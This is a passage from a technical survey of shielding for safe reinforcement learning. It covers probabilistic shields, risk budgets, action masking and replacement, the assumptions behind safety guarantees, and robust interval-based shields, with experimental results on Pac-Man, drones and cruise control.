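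In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) compare an action's risk with that of the safest alternative. They apply the method to the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first observe how the ghosts behave in small mazes and turn the frequencies of their moves into probabilities. They then build an MDP that leaves out the dots and contains only the players' positions and whose turn it is. Finally, a model checker, a program that verifies properties of a model, computes the lowest probability of being caught after each possible move.

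An earlier version of the work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), gives the rule for allowing an action a in state s:

δ · risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available. The shield can also change δ during a run, and Jansen and colleagues lower it when the agent stops making progress.

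In the chain of Könighofer and colleagues, this rule blocks B everywhere for any δ above zero, because A has no risk and B has some. If the safest action in each state had a risk of 0.05, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow a risk of up to 0.1 at every step. δ does not limit the risk of the whole run in either case. Jansen and colleagues point out that a sequence of bad choices can still violate the safety property with high probability. They mention a stricter alternative that assumes the worst choices after each action, but note that it could leave the agent with no allowed action.

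The shield was still useful in the experiments. During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. With two ghosts in a larger maze, it won 4% without the shield and 40% with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it never won either way, although the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. The model checker looked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent.

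*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured how often total risk exceeds a set threshold under a step-by-step shield. The shield tested was a variant that allows actions up to a fixed amount riskier than the safest one. Across four environments, each with three agents and three thresholds, total risk exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. In a power-management task, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 0.479, and the shield blocked none of its actions, even when the threshold was 0.01.

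### Risk on the paths not taken

One fix is to have the shield record the risks the agent has already taken, which is enough to enforce "B at most once" on the chain. However, Heck and colleagues use a five-state MDP to prove that memory can't solve the problem in general.

A fair coin sends the agent to a left or a right state. In each, it can choose a harmless action or a fatal one, and its total risk may not exceed 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action only on the left, or only on the right, has a total risk of 0.5, which is allowed. An agent that would choose it on both sides is certain to fail.

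Suppose the coin sends the agent left and the agent proposes the fatal action. The history so far doesn't show what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows the action on both sides, it lets through an agent that always fails. If it blocks the action on one side, it interferes with a safe policy that takes the fatal action only on that side. A similar MDP exists for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so no shield can always be both safe and maximally permissive once some risk is allowed.

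Heck and colleagues examine two ways to handle the missing information. Their "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent made the safest choices on all other paths. It adds up the excess risk of each choice so far, weighted by the probability of reaching it, and restricts the agent to the safest actions once the sum would exceed the allowance. In the coin example, the fatal action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on either side, so the shield allows it on both, and the total risk can reach 1. The "pessimistic" shield assumes that the agent made the worst choices on all other paths. This makes it safe, but it blocks the fatal action on both sides. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as a zero-risk shield.

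A better compromise is to allow the fatal action on one side only. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it is safe but allowing anything more would make it unsafe. They prove that every MDP has one. To approximate it, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a record of the agent's past proposals. They allow a proposal if even the riskiest policy this would permit stays within the threshold. The result depends on the order in which they consider the proposals, as with the lists of Junges and colleagues, but here each entry includes the history that led to the proposal.

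The shield may take proposals from the agent's own training, but it can add them only after a run ends. Otherwise it could approve the fatal action on the left during a run that goes left, and the one on the right during a run that goes right. Each approval would look safe on its own, but together they would let the agent fail in every run.

Allowing a small risk can give an agent much more freedom. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a zero-risk shield allowed 2% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety. With a threshold of 0.2, the shield built from recorded proposals allowed 97%, at a total risk of 0.125. In a large drone environment, the share of choices allowed rose from 16% to 74%. But for an agent that acted at random in a smaller drone environment, this second shield allowed no more than the zero-risk one. A random agent rarely repeats a history, so past approvals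 probably seldom applied.

### A risk budget

The coin example is hard because the shield has no information about what the agent would do if the coin landed the other way. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent commit to how it will divide the risk between the two outcomes before it observes how the coin lands.

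They extend each state s with a number q, the remaining risk budget, which starts at λ. (They call it a "safety level".) When the agent chooses an action a, it also chooses a new budget q(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. Two conditions apply:

- Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q. The expected next budget may not exceed the current one.
- q(s′) ≥ β(s′), where β(s′) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from s′ that any policy can achieve. The agent may not promise a lower risk than is possible.

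In a bad state β is 1, so the agent has to set aside a budget of 1 for it. On the chain of Könighofer and colleagues, the agent starts in S0 with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the first condition becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q(S1) ≤ 0.1

which leaves q(S1) = 0. One B uses up the whole budget, and the agent can take only A afterwards. If it takes A first, it can keep the full 0.1 and use B in a later state. With an initial budget of 0.19, the same calculation would leave 0.1 after the first B, exactly enough for a second.

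The agent may also choose actions at random, as long as the average meets the condition. With a budget of 0.05, it could toss a coin to decide whether to take B. In Heck and colleagues' example, it could assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. In Junges and colleagues' example, an agent that takes a has enough budget left in s₁ for d, but too little to take c with certainty. If it takes b, c is available. The designer therefore no longer has to forbid a or c in advance.

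Verification supplies β before learning starts. The usual method, value iteration, repeats a calculation like the one for x_h until the values barely change. It approaches β from below, so stopping early could make the shield accept budgets that no policy can stay within. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also provides an upper bound, and use that bound in place of β.

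Their safety theorem states that every memoryless policy in the extended MDP reaches a bad state with probability at most λ. A memoryless policy chooses actions based only on the current state and budget. The proof shows by induction that, from a state with budget q, the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most q. For n = 0, this holds because the agent either isn't in a bad state or has a budget of 1. For n + 1 steps, the risk is the average of the n-step risks from the next states. Each of these risks is at most the next state's budget, and the first condition keeps the average of those budgets at or below q. Since the bound holds for every n, it also holds for the whole run.

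The theorem covers untrained policies as well as trained ones, so the limit applies from the first training run. But it applies to each run separately, so with λ = 0.01, a thousand training runs may still include about ten accidents.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in these environments:

| Environment | What the agent must avoid | States | λ | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
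| Media streaming | using the fast setting more than 20 times in 40 steps | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | bombs | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | bombs | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | lava | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | a ghost | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

The agent moved in a random wrong direction 10% of the time in the colour bomb environment and 4% of the time in the bridge environment. It learned using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training neural networks. The comparison included PPO without a shield, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation.

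The agent with the risk budget stayed within λ throughout training in every environment. In the colour bomb and bridge environments, its average reward also reached or nearly reached 1, the reward for reaching a goal. It learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in the bridge environments, where it had to find a safer route across the bridge or around the lava while the unshielded agent quickly learned to go straight ahead. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues expect that the extended MDP can also slow learning because it is larger than the original.

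The other two constrained methods appeared to learn the safety limit but did not optimise the reward in any of the environments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected the strict limits were the reason, so they repeated the comparison with λ = 0.5. Constrained policy optimisation then found the best policy in the media streaming task and the first colour bomb environment while staying roughly within the limit, but it took much longer than the shielded agent. The Lagrangian method did not converge in either. These results are averages over three training runs instead of the usual ten. The shield also had the advantage of being given the exact transition probabilities relevant to safety, while the other methods had to learn about risk from experience.

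## How does the agent learn on the actions that remain?

A risk budget or a list of allowed actions protects the agent only if something enforces it at every step. The simplest way is masking, which lets the agent choose only from the allowed actions. With replacement, the agent can choose any action, but the shield swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one before the agent acts. If the actions are continuous, like a steering angle or a thrust, the shield can also move an unsafe choice to the nearest safe value, which is called projection.

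### Masking

Masking gives the learner a new MDP with the same rewards and transition probabilities but without the blocked actions. If the safety rule, like the train's braking rule, concerns a sequence of events, the allowed actions also depend on the shield's state. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner receives the shield's state along with the environment's state.

Q-learning needs two changes. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the shield allows in state s. The agent picks its actions from A(s), both when it explores at random and when it takes the action with the highest entry. The update rule stays the same, except that the maximum runs only over the allowed actions in the next state:

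Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The change to the maximum is easy to forget, and omitting it can ruin the result. In the row of five cells from the section on verification, the shield blocks "right" in cells 2 and 3. Suppose the reward is −1 for going left in cell 1, where the agent stays put, and −2 for every other move, with γ = 0.9. The best policy is to stay in cell 1 forever, which has a value of −10. Going right first has a value of about −12, because the agent then has to come back.

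If the table starts with zeros, the entries for the blocked moves stay at zero because the agent never tries them. An unrestricted maximum uses these zeros in cells 2 and 3, so the entry for "right" in cell 1 settles at −2. The entry for "left" in cell 1 settles at −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8, so the agent keeps leaving cell 1 when it should stay there. With the restricted maximum, the entries settle at their true values.

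*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) restricts the maximum for this reason. Its controller also keeps each command close to the previous one to avoid sudden jumps. That limit applies only when the agent chooses an action, so the maximum still covers every action the shield allows.

Deep learning algorithms replace the table with a neural network. In PPO, the network gives each action a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The masked version replaces the score of each blocked action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. Masking the third action reduces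 its probability to practically zero and raises the others to 0.33.

Training then adjusts the scores along a gradient. If the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, the gradient without a mask is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the mask it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so training doesn't adjust the blocked action's score. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, because in any state the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

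In one test of masking, the agent ordered a worker to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. The mask blocked invalid actions, such as giving an order to an empty cell, rather than dangerous ones. On the largest map, only about 2 of 576 cells held a unit that could take orders. The masked agent reached a return of 40 on all four maps. Unmasked agents received either a penalty or no reward for invalid actions. They reached a return of 40 only on the smallest map, and only with a penalty of 0.01. On the three larger maps, their average return never exceeded 1. Most of the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid actions but hardly ever found a resource.

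*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) offers an explanation for poor results of this kind when an agent has to learn which actions are permitted. Whether an action is permitted is fixed, while rewards vary by chance, and a method that combines the two in one signal treats both as noisy.

### Replacement and projection

Masking requires checking every action before the agent chooses, while replacement requires checking only the proposed action and, if it fails, finding one safe alternative. Replacement is therefore useful when checks are slow or when, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, the learning algorithm has no masked version. It also works on an already trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

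The substitute for an unsafe action can be a random safe action or a fixed fallback, such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the first safe action on the list, and chooses a substitute only if all of them are unsafe.

Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. The train from the section on verification, travelling at 20 metres per second, needed 230.4 metres of track ahead to accelerate safely at 0.5 metres per second squared. If only 225 metres were left and the throttle were continuous, a projecting shield would reduce the acceleration to about 0.24 metres per second squared, the highest value that still lets the train stop in time.

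More complicated systems commonly use model predictive control. At each step, a solver looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. It keeps the first action as close as possible to the agent's proposal. If the solver finds no such sequence, the system follows the rest of its previous plan.

Krasowski and colleagues had trouble with projection in practice. It moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe range, and after a few corrections the next safe range can be very small. Rounding errors can then leave the solver without a solution. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller.

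They also propose a continuous form of masking, which rescales the agent's whole action range to fit the safe range. If actions range from −1 to 1 but only those between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Their formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, so it may exclude many safe actions when the true safe range is off-centre.

### Which action gets the credit?

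Replacement and projection create a problem that masking avoids for discrete actions. Suppose the agent in cell 3 proposes "right", the shield executes "left" instead, and a reward of 5 follows. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this, shown here with a penalty of 2 for an unsafe proposal:

| Method | What the learner records |
|---|---|
| Naive | "right" earned 5 |
| Adaption penalty | "right" earned 3 |
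| Safe action | "left" earned 5 |
| Both | "right" earned 3, and "left" earned 5 |

If the agent selects "right" and the shield substitutes "left", the naive method credits "right" with the reward that "left" produced. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the shield's action instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises training the critic, the part of the learner that estimates returns, on the executed action.

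The naive record still gives a correct estimate as long as the shield stays on. Krasowski and colleagues describe the altered MDP in which such an agent learns, where an unsafe action has the transition probabilities and expected reward of its replacement. In cell 3, "right" is therefore effectively a second name for "left". But the agent has to learn the same value under two names, and random substitutes make the estimate for "right" noisier.

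What the agent should record also depends on the algorithm. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from an action regardless of how it was chosen. PPO is on-policy and assumes that its data come from the current policy. Recording an action that the shield chose breaks that assumption, because the policy may almost never take that action.

The choice of record mattered in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, in which a simulated quadrotor had to hold its position despite disturbances. Rewards were negative, so values closer to zero are better. Under random replacement, discrete-action PPO averaged −0.13 with the naive record and −0.42 with the safe-action record. TD3, an off-policy algorithm, did about equally well with both (−0.19 and −0.18).

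The adaption penalty performed best on average. Unlike a penalty for accidents, it takes effect as soon as the shield rejects a proposal. With projection, it improved discrete PPO from −0.34 to −0.24. With random replacement, it improved discrete PPO from −0.13 to −0.11, and the trained agent then hardly ever needed correction. But TD3 fell slightly, from −0.19 to −0.21.

The size of the penalty also affects the agent's return. In the drone experiments of *Safety Filtering While Training*, the penalty was a weight α times the squared size of the correction. The average return was highest with α = 1, at 214.1, and fell to 202.4 with α = 100.

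### Why the shield has to stay on

Training behind a shield doesn't teach the agent to be safe without it. Under masking, the agent never experiences what a blocked action does, so its score for that action isn't based on evidence. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return on the largest map fell from 40 to 17. The agent tried to give orders to invalid units about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

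If the shield replaces a rejected action but the agent still receives a reward for proposing it, the agent has no reason to stop. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the agent's optimal policy is then likely to include unsafe actions. Punishing these actions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the shield has to remain active either way.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, agents that had trained with the filter depended on it heavily when the penalty was small:

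| Penalty weight α | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A penalty weight of 10 or more preserved the average return, but even these agents, as mentioned earlier, were not safe without the filter.

Adding a filter only after training also has drawbacks. A drone trained with neither a filter nor penalties had a return of 222.1 without the filter and 200.2 with it. Such a controller can repeatedly choose actions that would violate a constraint, and the filter's corrections then make the drone's movements jerky. An agent that trains with the filter can learn to account for it.

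### Does a shield speed up learning?

A shield can speed up learning considerably when avoiding danger is the hard part of the task. In one experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages on a grid without hitting buildings or a second drone, which the shield treated as hostile. The shielded and unshielded agents both learned with masked PPO. They received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for violating safety and a small penalty for each step.

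Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated safety and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many collisions. Much of the shielded agent's advantage came from the model behind the shield, which provided information about collisions that the unshielded agent had to learn from experience.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern in two small grid worlds, one with slippery ground beside lava and one with an adversary. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training. In the lava world, the unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it violated safety throughout training.

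The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues gives a more mixed picture. They trained five algorithms ten times each, with and without shields. The shielded agents earned more at the start and converged about as fast as the unshielded ones or faster. The table shows the average reward of the trained quadrotor policies for three of the algorithms, all using the naive record:

| Algorithm | No shield | Masking | Random replacement | Projection |
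|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

Replacement did best on average over all five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it partly because it is easy to implement. But each of the three methods did best with one of the algorithms in the table, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

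The results differ even more without a shield. TD3 and continuous PPO failed to learn the task, and their trained policies had violation rates of about 95%. Shielding helped both greatly. Discrete PPO learned to fly without violations even without a shield, and its reward was higher than with any of the three shields in the table.

One possible reason is that an agent can learn from unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that unshielded agents may learn more about how the system moves, and Könighofer and colleagues add that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise. A shield can also slow exploration by replacing the actions the agent chose. The risk-budget agents in the previous section were also slower than unshielded PPO.

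The speed of learning also depends on whether it is measured in training steps or computing time. In the main experiment of *Safety Filtering While Training*, a simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following it exactly would have violated them. The paper combined three changes to standard PPO: it filtered the drone's actions, penalised corrections, and started each run only from states that the filter could certify as safe.

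The drone then passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with standard training, and reached 80% of its final return ten times faster. Compared with training that used a well-chosen penalty for violations, it passed 200 in 1.8 times fewer steps and reached the 80% level seven times faster.

However, each step took about five times as long to compute, because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem. Training with the filter therefore took about twice as much computing time as standard training to pass a return of 200, even though it took fewer steps. The extra time matters less when each step is slow anyway. In a more detailed simulation that included the drone's own software, a step took 16.4 milliseconds with the filter and 14.4 without.

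The controllers from this second simulation then flew a real drone. The best had a return of 316.1, compared with 263.5 after standard training. But standard training with a penalty for violations reached 311.7, so most of the gain did not require a filter.

Filtering made training much safer. In the main experiment, 0.22% of training steps violated a constraint, compared with 82.8% under standard training. The remaining violations occurred because the constraints were softened, rather than strictly enforced, so that the solver could always find an answer. This also made training more efficient.

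### Replacements chosen with the reward in view

A fixed fallback can keep an agent safe and still stop it from ever finishing its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose replacements by their expected return. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning in which the agent also has a model of the environment and uses it to practise in simulation. Their shield works on an agent that has already trained without one:

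1. Check whether the agent's preferred actions would stay safe for the next N steps. If they would, let it continue.
2. Otherwise, copy the part of the Q-table that covers the states within reach.
3. Simulate steps from these states, replacing every unsafe action as the real shield would, and update the copy with the results.
4. Choose the action with the highest value in the copy, or occasionally a random one, and check that it is safe before executing it.

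The original table stays unchanged. The occasional random action is there to get the agent out of loops.

In the first test, Jin and colleagues placed new obstacles across the agent's learned route. Without a shield, the agent crashed into them. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it stood still forever. With the predictive shield at N = 1, it got around the obstacles in 6% more steps than the shortest path. Looking two steps ahead reduced the excess to 5% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. With N = 0, the agent got stuck in a loop.

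In the second test, a gate was closed at first and opened at the third time step. The "stop" shield did best, because waiting at the gate happened to be optimal. The predictive shield needed about 6% more steps than the optimum, and an agent that had retrained in the new environment needed 35% more. If the gate had stayed closed for longer, going around would have been better, but the "stop" shield would have kept the agent waiting.

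Jin and colleagues argue that their method finds the best safe action values if the model is complete, the surroundings don't change and the horizon covers every reachable state. Moving obstacles make this much harder. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in the grids used in these experiments. A shield that must avoid all of those cells leaves the agent few routes.

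## What is guaranteed, and under which assumptions?

A shield restricts the agent, sometimes severely, in exchange for a provable guarantee. If the shield allows no risk, every policy the agent follows satisfies the specification in the model, both during training and in later use. This holds from the first random policy onward, even though most of the policies the agent follows during training are poor.

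Heck and colleagues make this precise by treating the shield as a function that maps each policy to another. The shield is safe if every policy it outputs is safe, even when the input policy acts at random, depends on the whole history or steers toward a collision.

The induction proof of safety uses only the facts that the agent starts in the winning region and that every action it executes is on the list of allowed actions. It doesn't depend on the learning algorithm or the reward, so a designer can change the reward or switch from Q-learning to PPO without verifying anything again. If a programmer gives the reward the wrong sign, or a bug corrupts the neural network's weights, the agent will propose different actions, but the shield will still let only allowed ones through.

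With a risk threshold λ, the guarantee is that each run reaches a bad state with probability at most λ. The safe lists of Junges and colleagues and the risk budget both provide this guarantee, but shields that evaluate each step separately do not. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield comparing each action with the safest alternative can fail to meet even the much weaker requirement that the choices made so far are consistent with at least one safe policy.

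### What has to be true outside the model

All of this concerns the model. Whether it carries over to a real drone or train depends on four assumptions.

The model must include every outcome that can really happen, though it may also include some that never do. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield for avoiding bad states remains valid as long as the model contains every real transition. They add that if the model misses real transitions, the same hard guarantee is generally impossible.

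A shield's guarantee can fail if its model omits even one possible outcome, as the hot-water tank from the section on verification shows. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. If a pressure surge forces 3 litres per second through the valve instead of the 2 that the model allows, the level can pass 100 litres before the valve may close again, although the shield approved every step. If the model had included such surges, the shield would have prevented this by forbidding the agent to open the valve above 90 litres, but that would also have restricted the agent on days without a surge.

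The specification has to express what the designer meant. In the first drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, the specification only forbids crashing into a building, so a drone can satisfy it and still hit another drone. A mistake in notation can also change what a specification means. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) studies a car that follows another car. It defines the gap as the absolute distance between the two and requires it to be at least zero. An absolute distance is never negative, so even a crash would satisfy this requirement as written. The paper's equations treat the gap as a signed number, which gives the intended meaning, but a proof of the literal version would have succeeded for any controller.

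The shield must also receive the correct state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the agent out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* works from camera images and likewise relies on its object detector. The train in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and may accelerate only if at least 230.4 metres of track remain. If 225 metres remain but a faulty sensor reports 235, the shield lets the train accelerate for a second. The train then needs about 210 metres to stop and has less than 205, so it overshoots by about five metres.

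Finally, the agent has to start in the winning region. If someone switches on the shield when the same train has only 150 metres left, the train cannot stop in time, because it needs 200 metres. The shield can then only choose the least dangerous action, which here is full braking. An event that the model excludes can also push the agent out of the winning region during a run.

### Checking the model at run time

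A program can partly check whether the model fits reality while the system is running. Fulton and Platzer call their version of this idea justified speculative control. It uses two formulas, which the proof assistant KeYmaera X derives from the verified model together with a proof that they are correct:

- The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action. It is true if the verified controller could have chosen that action.
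- The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the current state. It is true if the model can explain the change.

For example, if a car starts at position p with speed v and accelerates at A for t seconds, the model monitor checks that its new speed is v + At and its new position is p + vt + At²/2. A car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second should, after one second, be 11 metres further on and moving at 12 metres per second. If it is moving at only 10.5 metres per second, perhaps because its wheels are slipping on ice, the model does not describe the car's motion on this road correctly.

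At each step, the method does the following:

1. It checks the last observed change with the model monitor.
2. If the check succeeds, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor approves.
3. If the check fails, the agent may choose any action.
4. The agent executes its choice and learns from the result.

The argument for step 3 is that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so a forbidden action may now be the one that prevents an accident. Fulton and Platzer's theorem therefore applies only when the model describes the environment correctly. In that case, every state the agent reaches while learning is safe.

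The model monitor has two weaknesses. It detects a mismatch with the model only after it has happened, and the mismatch may itself be the crash. Fulton and Platzer also mention that monitors derived in this way can raise false alarms. A false alarm here would lift the restrictions on the agent even though the model was right, whereas in an ordinary safety system it leads to unnecessary caution.

They tested the method on a simulated cruise control, in which the following car can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting positions, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. In a second version, the gap between the cars suddenly shrank by 2 units with a probability of 5%, which the model did not allow for. The table shows from how many starting positions the policy crashed:

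| Training steps | Accurate model, with monitors | Accurate model, ordinary Q-learning | Sudden shifts, with monitors | Sudden shifts, ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10,644 | 3 | 10,950 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10,462 | 7 | 10,546 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 10,492 | 5 | 10,561 |

The zeros agree with the theorem. The comparison with ordinary Q-learning is less informative than it looks, because that agent had hardly learned the task: after 100,000 steps, it still crashed from 82% of the starting positions. The monitored agent was safe but not yet good at driving. With the accurate model and 100,000 training steps, it kept a steady distance behind the car in front for only 473 starting positions and lost that car for the other 12,375.

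Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent in step 3 for returning to states that the model describes. Crashes fell from 41 to 34 at the highest level of disturbance they tested, and from 3 to 2 at the lowest. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that the reward helps.

### Intervals instead of estimates

Building a shield that allows no risk requires knowing only which transitions are possible. If the risk threshold is above zero, the allowed actions also depend on the transition probabilities, which usually have to be estimated from data.

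A shield can be badly wrong if it assumes that an action's risk equals the observed frequency of accidents. Suppose the wind blows a drone into a wall on 5% of its flights through a gap. There is a 36% chance of seeing no accident in 20 test flights. The estimated risk would then be zero, and the shield would let the drone fly through the gap without limit.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval that very probably contains the true value. They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method in statistics. For an outcome that never occurred in N tries, it runs from 0 to

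1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

where τ is the highest acceptable chance that the interval misses the true probability. With τ = 0.05, the upper end is 0.168 after 20 tries and 0.0037 after 1,000.

The guarantee requires every interval to be right. If the model has ψ transitions, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most ψτ. For an overall confidence of 95% with 1,000 transitions, τ therefore has to be 0.00005. This raises the upper end of the interval from 0.168 to 0.41 after 20 tries, and from 0.0037 to 0.0105 after 1,000 tries.

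An MDP with sets of possible probabilities in place of exact ones is called a robust MDP. Verification treats it as another game. The agent chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses the most harmful probabilities that the intervals permit. Let β(s) be the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from state s against this opponent. It is 1 in a bad state, and otherwise

β(s) = min over a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′)

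where P(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals. Worst-case value iteration applies this equation repeatedly until the values settle.

To find the worst distribution for an action, one can give every next state its lower bound and then distribute the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state. The following made-up example has three possible next states:

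| Next state | Risk from there | Estimated probability | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Near the wall | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open air | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under the estimates, the action's risk is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09. In the worst case within the intervals, it is 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.16. An agent with 0.1 left in its risk budget could take the action if the shield used the estimates, but not if it used the intervals.

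The rest of the shield works like the risk budget in the section on small risks, except that the expected next budget must stay within the current one even for the worst probabilities in the intervals.

The soundness theorem has a simple form. If the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals, every policy that follows the shield keeps the risk in the real environment within the threshold. The reason is that the true probabilities are then one of the opponent's options, and the shield keeps the risk within the threshold against all of them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that an agent that has followed the shield so far always has a permitted way to continue. (Further theorems limit how much return the shield can cost.)

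The 95% confidence is separate from the risk threshold, which limits how often runs end badly. The confidence applies to the dataset, which is collected once. Up to one dataset in twenty may produce intervals that miss a true probability, and a shield built on such a dataset may allow a risk above the threshold in every run.

Samples alone can't prove that a transition doesn't exist, because an action that has led to the same state a thousand times may still lead elsewhere on the next try. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has a probability of at least p_min, a known value. Under the second assumption, enough samples can rule out an overlooked outcome. With τ = 0.05, ruling out a second outcome takes 72 tries with the same result if p_min = 0.05, and about 3,700 if p_min = 0.001. The samples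 can't confirm the value of p_min.

The experiments compared four shields on two versions each of the media streaming, colour bomb and Pac-Man tasks. One shield used the exact probabilities, one used observed frequencies, and two used intervals, one with knowledge of which transitions exist and one without. The last three learned from 10 to 20,000 samples of every action in every state.

With small and moderate numbers of samples, the shields built on observed frequencies often broke the threshold, even in tasks such as Pac-Man, where their agents earned high rewards. The interval shields stayed within the threshold in every task. With little data, they were restrictive and their agents earned less, and in the slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. As the number of samples grew, the rewards of these agents approached those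 earned under the shield with exact probabilities.

Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. A policy with a 5% risk of a violation per episode has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without one, so the experiments could miss small risks. They are still good evidence that shields based on frequencies fail, because those failures were large enough to see. The theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments that the interval shields are safe.

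The samples also came from a simulator, where the drone can try every action in every state without harming anyone. On a real drone, collecting thousands of samples of its most dangerous actions would cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent. If the simulator differs from reality, the intervals will contain the simulator's probabilities instead of the real ones.

### Old data and live experience

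Without a simulator, a shield can be built from existing records, such as the logs of an earlier controller. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) do this with a fixed dataset in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The agent then learns from the same data without acting in the environment, so training causes no accidents beyond any that happened during data collection.

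The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a margin of √(ln(2/τ) / 2N) on either side of an estimate from N tries. The resulting interval is simpler than the Clopper-Pearson interval but often wider. With τ = 0.05 and an estimate of zero after 1,000 tries, its upper end is 0.043, compared with 0.0037 for Clopper-Pearson. The method also requires knowing which transitions exist and which states are unsafe.

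Galesloot and colleagues give a weaker guarantee than Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. With high probability, after any action their shield allows, the agent could still behave so that its risk from then on stays within the threshold. Their shield, like others that check each step anew, does not limit the risk of a whole run. They chose this design to keep the computation manageable.

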